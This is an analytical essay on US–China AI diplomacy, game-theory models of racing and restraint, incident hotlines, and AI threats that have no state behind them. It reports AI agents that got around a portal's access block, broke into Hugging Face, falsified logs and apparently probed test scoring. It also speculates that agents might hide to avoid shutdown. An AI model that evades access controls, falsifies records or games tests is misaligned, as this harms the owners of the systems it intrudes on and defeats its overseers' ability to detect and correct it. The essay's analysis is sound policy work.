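When the risk is low, each state does better by racing, whether or not its rival does. Racing scores 5 instead of 0 against a rival that holds back, and −10 instead of −15 against a rival that races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get −10, although both would get 0 if they held back. They would need inspections and some penalty for cheating, because each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

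When the risk is high, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and neither state needs a treaty to see that.

The last column has the same risk of catastrophe, but each state fears its rival's lead four times as much. Holding back is still better if the rival holds back (0 instead of −10), but racing is better if the rival races (−50 instead of −60). The right choice therefore depends on the probability q that the rival holds back. On average, holding back scores −60(1 − q) and racing scores −10q − 50(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above 50%. If B rises to 70, q has to be above 71%.

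### What each framing changes

The national framing makes B larger. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side in the talks with China. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports his warning in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Taken literally, that warning makes B so large that the United States should hold back only if it is almost certain that China will too.

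The humanity framing raises C or the probability assigned to the catastrophe. In the low-risk case, a government that thought the catastrophe more than twice as bad would hold back regardless of what its rival did.

But a bigger danger doesn't always make it sensible to hold back alone. Against a rival that is racing, holding back is better only if (p₂ − p₁)C is greater than (W + B)/2. The left side is the extra harm to expect from a second racer, so the total danger doesn't affect this choice. Some campaigners think that a single superintelligence, whoever builds it, would kill everyone. If they are right, a second racer adds almost no risk, and a state that drops out gives up the lead and still faces the same catastrophe. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are both 50% and B is 10. Against a rival that races, racing scores −50 and holding back scores −60. Against a rival that holds back, racing scores −40,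 which is far worse than holding back too, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is even a 20% chance that its rival will. Warnings of this kind therefore support an agreement much more strongly than they support stopping first.

The two governments may also differ in how much they fear the other's lead. If the risk is high and only the United States puts that fear at 40, China will hold back anyway, and the United States could safely do the same if it knew this. Talks that show each side what the other believes could therefore help even if neither side promises anything.

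The model leaves a lot out. Governments decide every year how fast to develop AI, so a state that sees its rival speeding up can respond. This makes restraint easier to sustain, unless one side expects to win so completely that its rival will never be able to respond. Companies also do most of the development, and a president who wants to hold back has to make them comply.

### National measures that protect others

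A government can reduce the danger to other countries without meaning to. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain this using Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative linkage, where linkage is the connection between national and global security efforts. Linkage is positive when states agree on what the threat is and what needs protecting, and negative when they see each other as the threat.

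Suppose the US government worries that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon, so it orders developers to limit what their models can do in biology and tightens the screening of DNA orders. It intends these measures to protect Americans, but if they prevent an epidemic, they also protect people in Shanghai. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that many states could share a motive for such rules, because they all want to preserve their monopoly on the use of force. This argument seems more likely to persuade Chinese leaders than an appeal to humanity, since the Communist Party does not want private groups to acquire such weapons.

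Protecting model weights is a less obvious case. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The government might order companies to guard them purely to keep them from China, a competitive motive that would normally suggest negative linkage. But the same precautions also keep the model from criminals and terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures it takes.

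Other national measures make the rival less safe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention turning AI into a weapon, spending ever more on the race and, at the extreme, attacking another country's data centres. In the model, such measures raise B for the rival, because its leaders see more clearly what they would lose by falling behind. Chip controls may also raise B, even if American officials regard them as purely defensive.

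Measures with positive linkage can also be insufficient. American safeguards in biology achieve much less if somebody can download an equally capable Chinese model that has none. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think states can reasonably deal with shared risks on their own first, then negotiate over the parts that no state can handle alone. Those parts include models that anyone can download and accidents that cross borders.

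### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risks, at a summit in Britain. Two weeks later Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department, and the diplomat Yang Tao led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

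The two governments cooperated better at the United Nations that year, where each co-sponsored the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this affirmation. Any Chinese agreement on nuclear weapons was notable because China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

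Both sides gave up very little in the Lima statement, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American policy already required a person to make it. But the fear behind the statement was reasonable. The Soviet Union had built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to order a nuclear strike if its leaders were dead, and a state that worries about a surprise attack may be tempted to build something similar with AI. Each government can at least tell its own generals that the other has rejected the idea, though neither can verify this, because outsiders can't see how much a command centre leaves to its software.

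### The September agreement

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026 before December. At the first, in Beijing in May, they agreed on a Board of Trade. AI became a larger subject in September. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks, where the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end.

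*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the New York talks the countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the 2024 talks in Geneva. But the leaders in New York were more senior and came from a different part of government. They were a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade, whereas the Americans in Geneva were security officials and diplomats. Both men can speak for their presidents, which is an advantage, but the AI talks now depend on the trade relationship. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China has cut off unrelated talks during a dispute before. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones.

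Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the fact sheet that the White House published afterwards. The two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems far beyond human ability.)

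Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, soon wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said the next day that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to its rival. These remarks left very little for the two countries to do through the dialogue beyond exchanging information, though they don't contradict the agreement, which involves neither a global body nor shared technology.

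China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel as part of what it called an eight-point consensus, but it was more guarded about what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the name super intelligence, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported, and the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting still used "artificial intelligence". The name matters little, but the episode is a reason for caution when an American official is the only source for a claim that China has accepted something.

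Beijing also described the purpose of the dialogue somewhat differently. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports a Chinese statement describing dialogue as a way to develop the technology, which fits the Party's habit of mentioning development and safety together. A Chinese negotiator could therefore see chip access as a proper subject for the dialogue, while an American one would see it as a demand for concessions.

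### What a hotline would need

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could talk before a misunderstanding led to war. In 1971 they also promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That promise is a closer precedent, since an AI channel would probably be most useful for telling the other side that an incident was an accident.

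Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and gets into a Chengdu hospital's computers, which then fail. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States. Without a warning, they would reasonably suspect an attack, and someone in Beijing might propose responding in kind. If American officials call within the hour, they can explain what happened and tell the hospital how to shut the agent out. The harm to patients may be the same, but the Chinese government has far less reason to retaliate if it believes nobody intended the harm.

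If one government uses the channel to say that an AI agent's attack was an accident, the other may not believe it, because a state that had attacked deliberately could say the same. The best evidence of honesty would be technical help that stopped the damage, but this would also show the other government how the agent worked and which weaknesses it had exploited. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government-funded broadcaster VOA that the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

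The governments haven't said what counts as an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed gave different definitions. Triolo thinks an agent that breaks into websites or other online resources in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By Chan's standard, an agent that reads a government's files but breaks nothing might not justify a call. In one recent case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include deliberate attacks that use AI. Including them would help in a crisis, but a government is unlikely to report an attack it launched.

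The broad meaning of *anquan* makes the definition harder. If an American chatbot spread banned political material in China, a Chinese regulator could consider it an *anquan* incident, while an American regulator could consider it free speech.

Each government also has to hear about an accident before it can report it. Triolo says both would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. Since November 2025, China has required operators of its most important networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. The United States has no federal rule of this kind for AI developers. California has one, but it generally gives developers 15 days, which is much too slow for a hotline. A company may also not know right away that it caused an incident. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible for the July attack on Hugging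 Face, according to its own report.

A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have tended to suspect that rivals want crisis channels so that they can safely behave more provocatively. An AI channel might escape this suspicion because Chinese companies could cause accidents too, but no such channel has yet been tested during a serious dispute between the two governments.

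### Bessent's November plan

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a private group. In prepared remarks that the Treasury released, he said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, and to set up the direct channel for alerts.

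Exchanging test methods is the most interesting of these ideas. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is useful to both countries, and a government can share it without giving away the model. The exchange could also ease distrust, since each side would learn which dangers worry the other enough to test for. But a detailed test of dangerous abilities can also serve as a guide to building them, so officials would have to choose carefully what to share. None of Bessent's plans would limit what either country builds.

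In November, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent spoke of a constructive relationship based on balance and reciprocity. Two months earlier, he had said nothing else would matter if China won the AI race. The audience probably explains part of the change, since he was speaking a week before a summit in China to people who favour good relations with the country. The two positions are also compatible, because someone who thinks losing the race would be a disaster can still want to avoid a war caused by a runaway program.

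China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Phoenix media group, reports that he called for making cooperation the main theme and managing differences carefully. He said the two countries should expand their cooperation in technology, trade and culture. Bessent presented AI as a risk that the two competitors share, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

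### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes how they held hands, hugged briefly and exchanged warm words. They discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate session. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as that round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the realistic goal was simply to start talking about how each country sees the risks. The leaders can't have had much time for that in an hour that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan.

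According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control.

The Americans announced more than that. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the commitment from the same interview: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

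The two versions differ greatly. Suppose a general orders an attack, and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets for two days. The second version allows this because a person launched the operation, but the first doesn't, because the drones make thousands of military decisions alone. Armies developing autonomous weapons could accept the second version without changing anything.

A person's involvement may also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's armed forces want AI to decide and act faster than an enemy. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless someone defines which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike, for example, has little control over it. Liao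 adds that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he thinks the two countries should work these out before a disaster forces them to.

Neither government put the understanding in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding would cover far more than the 2024 Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but both governments at least published the Lima statement.

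On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters at the White House that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or dates. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that technology outages at home had recently led him to replace his cyber director. Days earlier, he had rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen. He may see no conflict, since a deal between two presidents gives no power to an international body.

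| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| September agreement | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | The same |
| Human control | People must take part in military decisions, or at least in launching major operations | AI must always remain under human control |
| Next step | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination |
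| Chip limits of 16 November | Necessary, and separate from the military understanding | A new source of friction, which China opposes |

The accounts agree on the dialogue, the channel and the general principle of human control, but they differ on anything that would require a government to change its behavior. China may have accepted the military commitment in private and seen no need to publish it, but if it later breaks the commitment, it can truthfully say it never published one.

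The two countries have made little progress on the chip dispute since Geneva. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries protested. Global Times quotes He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, calling for the United States to take concrete steps to repair the damage. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

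### Cooperation, crisis management or deadlock

Rivals cooperate when each accepts a limit it would not have chosen alone. They manage crises when they try to keep accidents and misunderstandings from leading to war, while each continues to build what it wants. They are in deadlock when both acknowledge a common danger but neither accepts limits.

The United States and China are deadlocked over the development of AI. Xi and Trump have both said that the technology needs care, but neither has agreed to train a smaller model, delay a release or admit an inspector in return for the other doing the same. The two countries have begun to build a crisis management system for accidents, but so far they have done little more than agree to have one. It is not clear that their military understanding counts as cooperation, because nobody has shown that it stops either army from doing something it wants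 to do.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticized the chip approvals, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build confidence. In the model, that would raise q, the probability that the rival holds back. A higher q matters a great deal if fear of the rival is what prevents restraint, as in the last column of the table.

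Trust matters much less if a government thinks the risk is low, since a state in a prisoner's dilemma races even when it trusts its rival. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", which suggests he thinks the risk of catastrophe is low, while Bessent warns that losing the race would be very harmful. An administration that believes both has two reasons to race, and better communication with Beijing addresses only one of them. It is harder to judge what Chinese leaders believe. They talk more often than American leaders about keeping AI under human control, but they have said little publicly about how likely they think a catastrophe is or what they would give up to avoid it.

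Crisis management can make racing more attractive. Suppose better safety work and a reliable hotline reduced the risks in the model from the high-risk case to the low-risk one. Two states that had been holding back would then have a reason to race, and would end up with −10 instead of 0. But the United States and China are already racing, and for them the same change would improve the result from −35 to −10.

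The Cold War hotline had a similar record. It carried messages between Washington and Moscow during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 and probably reduced the chance of a clash between their navies. It did not slow the arms race, and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. The treaties that eventually limited missiles came from separate negotiations, in which each side gave something up.

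Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the trade truce runs out. A written list of incidents that each side must report would be a modest result, but stronger evidence of progress than another promise of human control, because each government would have to make its own companies report those incidents to it.

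## What changes when there is no single adversary

The American and Chinese governments can at least threaten each other and bargain. Many of the AI incidents that alarmed officials in 2026 had no foreign government behind them. AI agents broke into other people's computers during tests that American companies ran, and the companies said they hadn't intended it.

When there is no single enemy, the danger may come from the AI system, from scattered criminals and terrorists, from a country's own companies, or from several rival states at once. The right measures depend on whether there is anyone a government can hold responsible, deter or reach an agreement with.

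| Source of the danger | Who can take the blame | Can a government deter it? | Can a government bargain with it? | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system nobody controls | Its makers | Probably not | Hardly | Isolation, narrow permissions, secure records, ways to shut it down |
| Criminals and terrorists | The attackers, once investigators find them | Some of them | Rarely | Policing, screening of DNA orders, protection of model weights |
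| A country's own companies | The company | Yes, with fines and lawsuits | Yes | Audits, reporting duties, liability |
| Several rival states | Often unclear | Yes, if the victim knows who attacked | Yes, but each extra party makes it harder | Agreements among the few states that matter most |

A single incident can belong in more than one row, and governments have some freedom to choose which.

### The break-ins of 2026

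On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on public spending on medicine on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked access to some of the information and the agent found a way around the block. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

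In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and nobody noticed at the time. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

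OpenAI then searched its records for other misbehaviour and found the Medicare breach in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for security disclosures. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company blamed part of the delay on checking the facts, and that it had recently revealed six other cases of misbehaving agents.

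Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, and Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions, so one company's carelessness can't explain all of these incidents.

### How governments named the threat

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare breach in New York on 23 September and also described it in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He spoke of the agent almost as if it were a burglar, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But he was angriest with OpenAI for taking so long to tell him, and he wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that showed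 delays in Canberra too.

His deputy, Richard Marles, called the breach "utterly unacceptable" but its impact "relatively minor". Officials had worried about three other government websites, but the agents had read only public information there. The government needed no emergency powers to respond. It set up a taskforce, asked its signals intelligence agency to help with a forensic investigation, decided to move the portal's data to a newer platform, and considered referring the matter to the police.

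A government can't usefully impose sanctions on an AI agent, as it can on a person. In 2022, criminals broke into the Australian health insurer Medibank and took personal and health claims data belonging to about 9.7 million people. In 2024, Australia imposed sanctions on a Russian man it blamed for the attack.

The two great powers also avoided naming an enemy. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned two dangers that American and Chinese officials had discussed before their September summit: uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. His examples would embarrass neither side, and they left out careless companies and the two governments, although an American company's agents had just attacked Hugging Face.

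Before that summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's more measured call for AI to remain under human control. Xi's phrase is easy to agree with because it describes a danger without accusing anybody, but it also doesn't specify who must control AI.

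### When the danger is the system itself

Unlike a nuclear rival, an AI agent has little to lose from retaliation. It might still try to avoid a shutdown, which would stop it from finishing its task, but hiding could be the easiest way to avoid one. The Hugging Face agents falsified their logs even though no one had threatened them. Punishing agents that are caught could therefore make later agents harder to detect.

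Bargaining isn't much more promising. A few researchers have suggested offering AI systems something in return for revealing aims that their makers didn't intend. Trying this would take few resources, but nobody knows whether an offer means anything to today's systems, or how a company would check that the answer was honest.

The measures that fit are closer to fire precautions than to defence policy. Companies can keep untested agents off the internet, give them only the permissions a task needs, store records where the agents can't alter them, and require a person to approve risky steps. Website owners can replace old software. Moving Medicare's statistics to a better-protected platform helps against an agent, a thief or a foreign spy, so the government can do it without first deciding which it fears most.

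These precautions have limits. A country has far more old computer systems than it can replace quickly, and a much more capable AI might get past protections that work now. The useful response to that risk is to stop building such AI until the protections improve, which again means dealing with companies and governments.

### Criminals and terrorists

Governments cooperate much more easily against terrorists than against each other. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every country to stop the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Both votes were unanimous. No permanent member had to give up a weapon, and each had a reason to oppose armed groups it didn't control.

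An AI version of the 2004 resolution could require countries to screen DNA orders and make companies protect their model weights. Unlike most AI agreements, it would have some chance of avoiding an American or Chinese veto. But it wouldn't restrict the two countries' own AI programmes, which is much of the reason they might accept it.

Police can deter some criminals by catching others, but the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or who lives under a sympathetic government. Countries therefore have to rely more on preventing attacks. Prevention becomes much harder after somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because the police can't watch everyone who has downloaded it.

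An enemy without a state or a uniform is also easy to define too broadly. In 2002, when the United States wanted Chinese support for its war on terror, it put a little-known Uyghur group on a terrorist list. China has since used the threat of terrorism to justify the mass detention of Uyghurs. If great powers agree to fight the "misuse" of AI, they will have to list specific acts, such as making a pathogen, or some governments will count criticism of themselves as misuse.

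### A country's own companies

Companies were behind every incident described above. They should be the easiest actors for a government to handle, because it can find them, fine them and prosecute their managers. They will also bargain, since they want contracts, electricity and permission to build.

Ordinary criminal law may still fit badly, because laws against hacking are mostly written for a person who means to break in, while OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The Australian taskforce is looking at whether a crime occurred and whether the law suits a world with AI agents. Civil law offers a simpler approach. In many countries, the owner of a dangerous animal has to pay for the damage it does even if the owner took care, and nobody has to prove what the animal intended. A similar rule would give AI companies a reason to keep their agents contained.

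Such a rule could make companies hide accidents, so it would work better alongside a duty to report them quickly. That duty would also need to cover small incidents. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it was a warning about how agents behave when a website refuses them, and other governments could have used it in June.

Security language doesn't help much here. A president can hardly call a company an enemy while praising it for beating China. The voluntary White House Accord avoids the problem by asking companies to police themselves. A foreign government can be blunter but has less power. Cyprus Mail notes that Washington had already criticized Australia over its rules for social media firms, so fining an American AI company could easily start a trade dispute.

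### The Other

It is also easier to persuade people that their state is in danger than that humanity is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report Buzan and Wæver's claim that middle-sized collectives, such as states and civilizations, last longer as referent objects than humanity does. This may be because they have a clearer Other, meaning the outsiders against whom a group defines itself. In 1914, for example, French people who disagreed bitterly about religion and wages still saw themselves as distinct from Germans.

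Unlike carbon dioxide or an asteroid, human enemies also answer back, which keeps the hostility going. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* mentions that George W. Bush used the word "crusade" once in the days after 11 September 2001 and quickly backed away from it, but that Osama bin Laden later cited it at least five times. The remark helped bin Laden persuade Muslims that they were under attack, and his replies helped persuade Americans that they were too.

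The claim explains why national security appeals are so durable. It doesn't show that humanity can never be a referent object, or that cooperation needs an enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox in the middle of the Cold War. The Soviets donated over a billion doses of vaccine, Americans ran much of the campaign, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Both governments wanted the disease gone, and neither would fall behind by vaccinating people. (The Soviet Union also kept producing smallpox as a weapon, so even this success had its limits.)

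### AI as the common enemy

If nations need an Other, AI might become one for all of humanity. Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. An AI system that escaped and resisted every attempt to shut it down would resemble an invader far more than climate change does. The Hugging Face agents worked together and hid evidence of their actions, and newspapers soon called them "rogue".

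But unlike Reagan's aliens, AI systems have owners, and governments want to own better ones. If a Chinese AI agent blacked out part of Texas, few Americans would see it as an attack on humanity. They would ask who in China had built the agent and whether the blackout was really an accident. Even in Australia, where the agent responsible came from a friendly country, Albanese soon shifted his attention from the agent to the company.

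The COVID-19 pandemic recently tested whether a common, non-human danger brings rivals together. World leaders called the virus an enemy and said they were at war with it. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million people died as a result of the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 (cited in Martin 2022, *Climate Change and Global Security*). Yet the US and Chinese governments blamed each other. Trump called the virus the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan.

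Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did unite against Nazi Germany, but only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and their alliance fell apart within a few years of victory. If the most worried scientists are right about superintelligence, an alliance formed after the attack would be too late. A smaller disaster might come first and frighten governments into cooperating, but it might also convince each of them that it needs better AI to defend itself.

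Success would bring its own problems. Hobson and Corry warn that a powerful group could present its own interests as humanity's, and that talk of a single humanity hides how unequally people cause and suffer the largest dangers. They also worry that security measures against possible future harms could spread without obvious limit. This is a serious concern with AI because the enemy could be running on any computer, which gives governments a reason to monitor them all.

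### What climate change suggests

Governments have spent decades dealing with climate change, which has no enemy to defeat or make peace with. Olaf Corry argued in 2012 that they treat it less as a threat than as a risk, a process he called riskification. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize his argument, this kind of policy no longer depends on a danger to survival, makes room for social and economic goals, and replaces emergency action with long-term planning. They also cite a 2016 book by Thomas Diez and colleagues for the point that risk language often has no clearly defined Other.

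The lack of an enemy probably pushed governments in this direction. Military force can't stop the exhaust from a billion cars, so governments set fuel standards, tax carbon and build sea walls. These measures are dull, but they have survived changes of government that would probably have ended a state of emergency. The 2015 Paris Agreement has outlasted two American withdrawals. When countries adopted it, the UN's environment programme projected more than 3°C of warming this century. Ten years later, it projected somewhat under 3°C. Cheap solar panels account for much of that improvement, though subsidies and targets helped lower their price.

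The same record shows how much urgency governments lost. The world emits more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels now than it did in 2015, and projected warming, though under 3°C, is still far above the limits in the Paris Agreement.

Martin, a law professor, thinks climate change needs security language because security claims attract more money and attention than other claims. But he rejects framing it as a national security problem. In his account, a government that does so starts preparing for migrants and conflicts from other states and would rather adapt at home than cut emissions, which makes the collective problem worse. Something similar happens when a government worried about powerful AI concentrates on its rival's AI and does nothing about its own.

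Martin wants governments to speak of "global security" and to involve the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind UN members. That could work against small countries and armed groups, but it is much less likely to work on the great powers, because the United States and China could both veto limits on AI. In 2021, Russia vetoed even a mild resolution on climate and security.

Regulators also have less time to act on AI than on climate change. A climate policy adopted five years late still helps, although the delay does damage. Five years is longer than the time between the release of ChatGPT and the Hugging Face attack. If automated research speeds up progress as much as some scientists expect, a regulator who revises the rules every few years could miss the dangerous period completely.

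Risk language doesn't have to mean a slow response, however. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index falls by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020. Nobody had to declare an emergency or find a culprit, because regulators had agreed on the trigger years earlier. A similar rule could require AI companies to stop a type of experiment whenever an agent leaves its test environment. Such a rule would have been enough for the incidents of 2026, but perhaps not for a system that could hide its escape. Choosing triggers for dangers that nobody has seen yet would be the difficult part.

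### More than two rivals

The number of great powers depends on how an analyst defines the term. In a 2021 paper, Nathan Sears proposed that a great power is a state whose own capabilities could threaten humanity's existence. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that the United States, China and Russia qualified. He therefore called the system multipolar, meaning it has more than two great powers.

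Other scholars count the leading powers differently. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* argues that the world is still unipolar because only the United States can project military force everywhere. Richard Sakwa, of the University of Kent, sees two leading powers, America and China, above a group of "legacy" great powers such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan. He thinks Russia fears falling into the legacy group.

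Sears's definition is the most useful for a nuclear treaty, since a country with few aircraft carriers can still end civilization. It fits AI less well. Russia owes its place on the list mainly to its nuclear arsenal and is far behind in frontier AI, so an agreement to limit the largest models could start without it. But if powerful models become cheap to build, the list of countries that matter could grow well beyond three.

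Each additional state makes restraint more fragile. In the two-state model, a state that greatly fears its rival should hold back only if it sees a better than 50% chance that the rival will too. With more states, if one state racing is enough to ruin the arrangement, each has to expect all the others to hold back. The table assumes that the states decide independently.

| Number of other states | Chance that all hold back, if each does so with 90% probability | Probability each would need for the total to reach 50% |
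|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% |
| 6 | 53% | 89% |
| 7 | 48% | 91% |
| 20 | 12% | 97% |

Restraint survives six other states but not seven, even though every one of them is quite trustworthy.

Real governments watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If a few small states follow Washington or Beijing, they add little uncertainty. Negotiators can also write a treaty that binds nobody until all the important states have joined, but this gives each of them a veto. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still haven't. The calculation also treats every country's AI as equally dangerous. It makes more sense to begin with the two countries that build the most capable models, while there are still only two.

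Deterrence also weakens when several countries could plausibly be behind an attack, because the attacker is more likely to escape retaliation. If somebody sabotages an American data centre and China is the only plausible attacker, China can expect retaliation. If five countries are equally plausible, a president who retaliates against one of them will probably hit the wrong one.

### What middle powers can do

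Most governments, like Australia's, don't build frontier AI, but other countries' systems can reach their hospitals and ministries. The new American–Chinese channel for AI incidents is bilateral, so it doesn't entitle Australia to a warning about an agent that breaks into its health portal. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

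Middle powers can still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets. A rule that companies must report any intrusion within a day would be more effective if Australia, Canada, Japan and the European Union all adopted it, because a company might ignore one of these markets but would be unlikely to give up all four. Some countries also control things AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and other countries host large data centres. Middle powers have to use this power carefully, because the United States and China can both retaliate against their trade.

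Small countries have started great-power agreements before. In 1958 Ireland proposed that the UN stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The superpowers liked the plan partly because it kept nuclear weapons from other countries while requiring much less of the countries that already had them. A middle power would have the same advantage if it proposed keeping dangerous AI models away from terrorists, but not if it asked the United States and China to limit their own models.
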